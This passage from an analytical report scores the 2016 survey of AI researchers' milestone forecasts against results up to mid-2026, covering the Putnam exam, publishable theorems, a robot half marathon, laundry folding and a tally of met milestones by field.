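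The objection is that a verdict can then depend on a condition that respondents barely noticed. They were answering many other questions in a short survey, and even careful readers make mistakes. Alexander at first planned to mark speech transcription as unmet because he remembered the milestone as requiring AI to match the best human transcribers, but the actual wording is "a typical human". The survey didn't give some respondents a milestone with a condition and others the same milestone without it, so we can't measure how much any condition affected the forecasts.

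A reasonable compromise is to enforce a condition if dropping it would have noticeably changed the problem that researchers were considering in 2016. That means enforcing the conditions about high grades, new levels, the best players and playing from video, but not one about software that detects AI writing. It also means enforcing the limit on what the Python system receives, because in 2016 working out a program from examples was a very different problem from reproducing one the system had already seen. Python is therefore the least secure of the three milestones that AI has met on a loose reading, which is a problem for anyone who uses it as the main example of researchers underestimating progress.

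## How do the forecasts look ten years on?

Grace and colleagues closed the survey on 28 June 2016, so its ten-year mark passed in June 2026. It is now possible to score the fixed-years answers, which gave the chance of reaching each milestone within ten years. Nobody could test them in 2023. The 32 median answers add up to an expected total of about 13 milestones, while the fixed-probability answers imply about 18.

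### What the ten-year answers implied

The figure of 13 is the sum of the ten-year medians that AI Impacts published (12.9 before rounding). The figure of 18 uses Levermore's method, which rounds each forecast down to 10%, 50% or 90%. Ten years after the survey, this method puts nine milestones at 90%, nineteen at 50% and four at 10%, for a total of 8.1 + 9.5 + 0.4 = 18. Drawing straight lines between the medians instead of rounding down gives 18.4.

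The survey team published neither total. Both are rough sums calculated for this report, and a sum of medians can differ from what the group expected, as the gap between the median and mean answers for the essay showed. The 18 also depends on respondents' tendency to answer "ten years". For 21 of the milestones, the median date for either a 50% or a 90% chance was exactly ten years away, so the same rounding after nine years gives fewer than ten milestones.

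If AI had met 15 or 16 milestones by June 2026, it would have been ahead of the forecast from the fixed-years answers and behind the one from the fixed-probability answers. The paper's figure of 20 milestones expected within ten years instead counts the milestones that respondents gave at least even odds, many of them barely above even.

In the verdicts below, a milestone counts toward the ten-year total only if somebody had demonstrated it by the end of June 2026. This rule is conservative, because a task can be feasible up to a year before anyone demonstrates it.

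### The Putnam competition

The Putnam is a six-hour mathematics exam for undergraduates, with 12 problems and a maximum of 120 points. According to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026), 4,335 students sat the exam in December 2025. Their median score was 2 and the highest was 110. The milestone requires AI to "perform as well as the best human entrants". In the fixed-probability group, the median forecasts were a 10% chance of that by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2051. The fixed-years group gave it a 5% chance within ten years.

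AI did it in December 2025. The startup Axiom received the problems from an official proctor as each half of the exam began, and its program AxiomProver went on to solve all 12, according to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). The program wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so the marking isn't in doubt. Another system, described in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), solved 11 within nine hours. By June 2026 two more had solved all 12, according to *LEAP* (2026).

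Time is the condition most open to dispute. AxiomProver had solved only eight problems when the exam ended, which would be worth 80 points, far below the best student's score. But the milestone's wording has no time limit. The organizers also let their official jury grade six AI entries, and *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the best scored 86%, or about 103 points, which would have placed it among the top three students. A grader who requires an AI to beat the best student would reject that entry, but not AxiomProver's 12 proofs.

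An earlier result is less convincing because the exam problems were already public. VentureBeat reported that DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90.

The Putnam milestone arrived about 25 years before its median date and more than five years before its 10% date. The 2022 respondents, whose forecasts for most other tasks were worse, came much closer on this one, with a median of 2027 according to Alexander's table.

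### Publishable theorems

Proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal had the latest median date of any milestone, 2066. The fixed-years group gave it a 5% chance by 2026. The wording requires AI to do this "routinely and autonomously", "including generating the theorems to prove".

AI hadn't met that description by June 2026, even on a loose reading. In January, GPT-5.2 Pro solved several of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says that mathematicians generally regard these as relatively easy. One had appeared in a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. On 10 June, Scientific American reported that the best AI system in a test of ten research-level problems had got six or seven right, and that some of the wrong answers had cost almost $1,000 each.

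Models also often failed to notice when a theorem was false. *Beyond Benchmarks* took results from recent papers, altered them to make them false, and asked models to prove them. GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a false proof 72% of the time. The next-best model did so 38% of the time, and many were below 20%.

The evidence became far stronger in October, when OpenAI released 722 papers with AI-created solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math* covers the release. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in "New Math from OpenAI", reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

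Many of these results are clearly good enough for a top journal. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a proof that five colors are not enough to color the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a color. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens wrote that another result had seemed like "complete science fiction". Progress on about one problem in eleven may still count as routine, because these were open problems and few mathematicians would expect to do better.

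The dispute is about who chose the theorems. OpenAI supplied the problems, so on a strict reading the model did only part of the task. It probably made some choices, though. One paper proves that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows with matrix size, is at most 9/4, and the model may well have had to work out which bound it could prove. But improving a bound that people already care about is much easier than thinking of a question that a top journal would find interesting. *Beyond Benchmarks* lists conjecturing among the skills it doesn't test.

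The most famous AI proof of the year doesn't meet this condition either. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's AI (Associated Press, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). But the AI neither chose the theorem, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, nor worked alone.

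On a loose reading, AI met the theorem milestone in October 2026, four months too late for the ten-year count but 40 years before the median forecast date. On a strict reading, AI still has not met it.

### The five-kilometre race

The race milestone is to beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets "using a bipedal robot body". The fixed-probability group's median forecast was ten years, and the fixed-years group gave it a 30% chance within that time.

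On 19 April 2026, a two-legged robot built by the phone maker Honor won a half marathon for robots in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The previous year's winner had taken 2 hours and 40 minutes, according to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot runs faster than any person ever has* (2026). The human record is 57 minutes and 20 seconds, according to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026). The winning robot steered itself, but a remote-controlled one finished faster, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds.

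AI probably met the running milestone on both readings, two months before the ten-year mark, although nobody has held the race that the survey describes. The robots ran 21 kilometres alongside a human event, not against its runners. But the winning robot averaged 11 minutes and 57 seconds per five kilometres, and no person has run that distance in under 12 minutes. The lack of a direct contest matters less here than it does for StarCraft, because a human runner can't exploit a weakness in the robot's strategy. Some robots were still unreliable, and one fell at the start line, but the milestone only requires a robot that can win.

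### Folding laundry

Laundry folding was expected much sooner, with fixed-probability medians of late 2021 for a 50% chance and 2026 for a 90% chance. The robot has to fold "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee", and speed has been the main obstacle.

In 2022 the robot system SpeedFolding held the record, folding 30 to 40 garments an hour. NPR (2022) compared this with a dry cleaner's estimate that a person folds an average load in about 20 minutes, enough time for SpeedFolding to fold 10 to 13 garments. At a trade show in January 2026, a Dyna Robotics robot folded T-shirts without help, but it was slow and often needed up to five attempts to catch a corner, according to heise online's *Dyna-robot folds laundry by itself* (2026). Its performance was well below that of a shop employee.

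In September, after the ten-year mark, the company XYZ cut its robot's folding time from about 50 seconds to 25, with a 96% success rate (Financial News, *Optimizing a Chinese Robot with AI Cuts Clothing-Folding Time by 25 Seconds*, 2026). If that is the time for one garment, the robot could fold 48 garments in the dry cleaner's 20 minutes.

Another company, Sunday, put its Memo robot in 20 homes that autumn. 周 reported in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (2026) that Memo folded 1,860 garments and worked without remote control 99.8% of the working time. That is good evidence that a robot can cope with unfamiliar clothes and rooms, but little evidence of how fast it works. The best test would be to time a robot and ordinary shop employees on the same pile of clothes and have somebody judge the folding without knowing who did it.

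### A Top 40 song and reading aloud

Both milestones had a fixed-probability median of 2026, and Levermore and Alexander marked them as unmet in 2023. They have not been checked here against newer evidence, so they stay open in the count below.

The song has to be "good enough to reach the US Top 40", and the system must produce the finished recording. People will probably disagree about what counts as "good enough", since a song can miss the chart for lack of promotion or reach it because people are curious about AI. If people wrote the lyrics or sang the vocals, the system wouldn't have produced the complete song.

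To meet the milestone for reading aloud, a system must produce a recording that an expert listener can't tell from a voice actor's. It might pass with a single sentence but fail with a long passage that needs changes of mood, so a fair test would give experts long recordings of both kinds without saying which was which.

### How many milestones had AI met by June 2026?

The table gives the median date from the fixed-probability questions and the chance within ten years from the fixed-years questions. For the five milestones disputed since 2023, it gives only the forecast and the verdicts.

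| Milestone | Forecast | Disputed condition | Main evidence | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam | 2051; 5% | Whether the exam's time limit applies | All 12 problems solved, December 2025 | Met, December 2025 | Probably met, December 2025 |
| Publishable theorems | 2066; 5% | AI must choose the theorems | 722 manuscripts on supplied problems, October 2026 | Not by June 2026; met in October | Not met |
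| 5 km race | 2026; 30% | Must beat people in a race | Half marathon in 50:26, April 2026 | Met, April 2026 | Probably met, April 2026 |
| Laundry | 2021; 55% | As fast as a shop employee | Slow in January 2026; about 25 seconds in September | Not by June 2026; arguably since autumn | Not shown |
| Top 40 song | 2026; 27.5% | "Good enough" to chart | None newer than 2023 | Not re-examined | Not re-examined |
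| Reading aloud | 2026; 50% | Must fool an expert | None newer than 2023 | Not re-examined | Not re-examined |
| Essay | 2023; 25% | – | – | Met, 2023 | Probably met, 2023 |
| Translation | 2023; 50% | – | – | Met, about 2024 | Probably met by 2025 |
| StarCraft II | 2021; 70% | – | – | Not met by 2023 | Not met by 2023 |
| Angry Birds | 2020; 90% | – | – | Not met by 2023 | Not met by 2023 |
| Python | 2026; 50% | – | – | Met, 2021 | Depends on "given only" |

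On the loose reading, AI had met at least 14 milestones by June 2026: the ten that Levermore counted in 2023, plus the essay, translation, Putnam and race milestones. It had not met the theorem or laundry milestones.

That leaves 16 with no verdict later than 2023. Besides StarCraft, Angry Birds, the song and reading aloud, they are:

- both translation tasks involving an unfamiliar language
- phone banking
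- recognizing an object from one picture
- Go with a human amount of practice
- playing a random computer game
- both Atari tasks
- Lego
- imitating Taylor Swift
- writing a bestseller
- working out the laws of a virtual world

The loose total could therefore be from 14 to 30, though it would reach 30 only if AI had succeeded at every one of these. On the strict reading, the minimum is 13 if the Python milestone fails, or 9 if the grader also rejects every "probably".

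Fourteen is slightly more than the 13 that the fixed-years answers implied. Chance alone could explain that difference, since it would typically move the total by two or three even if the milestones were independent of each other. But 14 is a minimum, because AI may also have met some of the other 16. The fixed-years group therefore probably underestimated progress, at least on the loose reading. To beat the fixed-probability forecast of 18, AI would need to have met at least five of those 16. Grace's 2020 verdict on the Atari games, if accepted, would count as one of the five.

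### Where the errors run by field

Researchers were furthest off in mathematics. They gave the Putnam and theorem milestones lower ten-year odds than any other milestone except the bestseller, and AI reached the Putnam milestone decades early. Their errors on language were smaller, with AI early on some milestones and late on others. It could transcribe speech and answer open-ended questions about four years before the median forecast dates, met the essay milestone on time, and reached the translation milestone a year or two late.

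In games, researchers mostly expected progress too soon. The median dates for StarCraft, Angry Birds and learning Atari games in 20 minutes had all passed by 2023 without success. The main exception was explaining a machine's moves, which AI managed four years early, but that is as much a language task as a game-playing one.

Levermore also found robotics behind schedule in 2023. That looks too simple after the half marathon, because the race milestone arrived almost exactly on its median date while laundry was more than four years late. Running repeats similar movements on a fairly predictable surface, whereas fabric crumples unpredictably, a difficulty that Knowable Magazine's *Need laundry folded?* describes.

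One explanation is that respondents judged tasks partly by how hard they are for people. Folding a shirt and playing Angry Birds are easy to learn, while the survey described the Putnam as difficult for the best young mathematicians. Axiom's mathematicians noticed that what was hard for them was not always hard for their program, and vice versa. It solved a problem that nearly all of them had failed to solve, but needed more than 2,000 lines to prove something they could explain in a few paragraphs.

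This doesn't explain why respondents expected AI to master StarCraft, which is hard for people, within five years. They may have been extrapolating from DeepMind's recent successes at Atari and Go. But with only two milestones in mathematics and three in robotics, a few tasks have a large influence on how each field looks.
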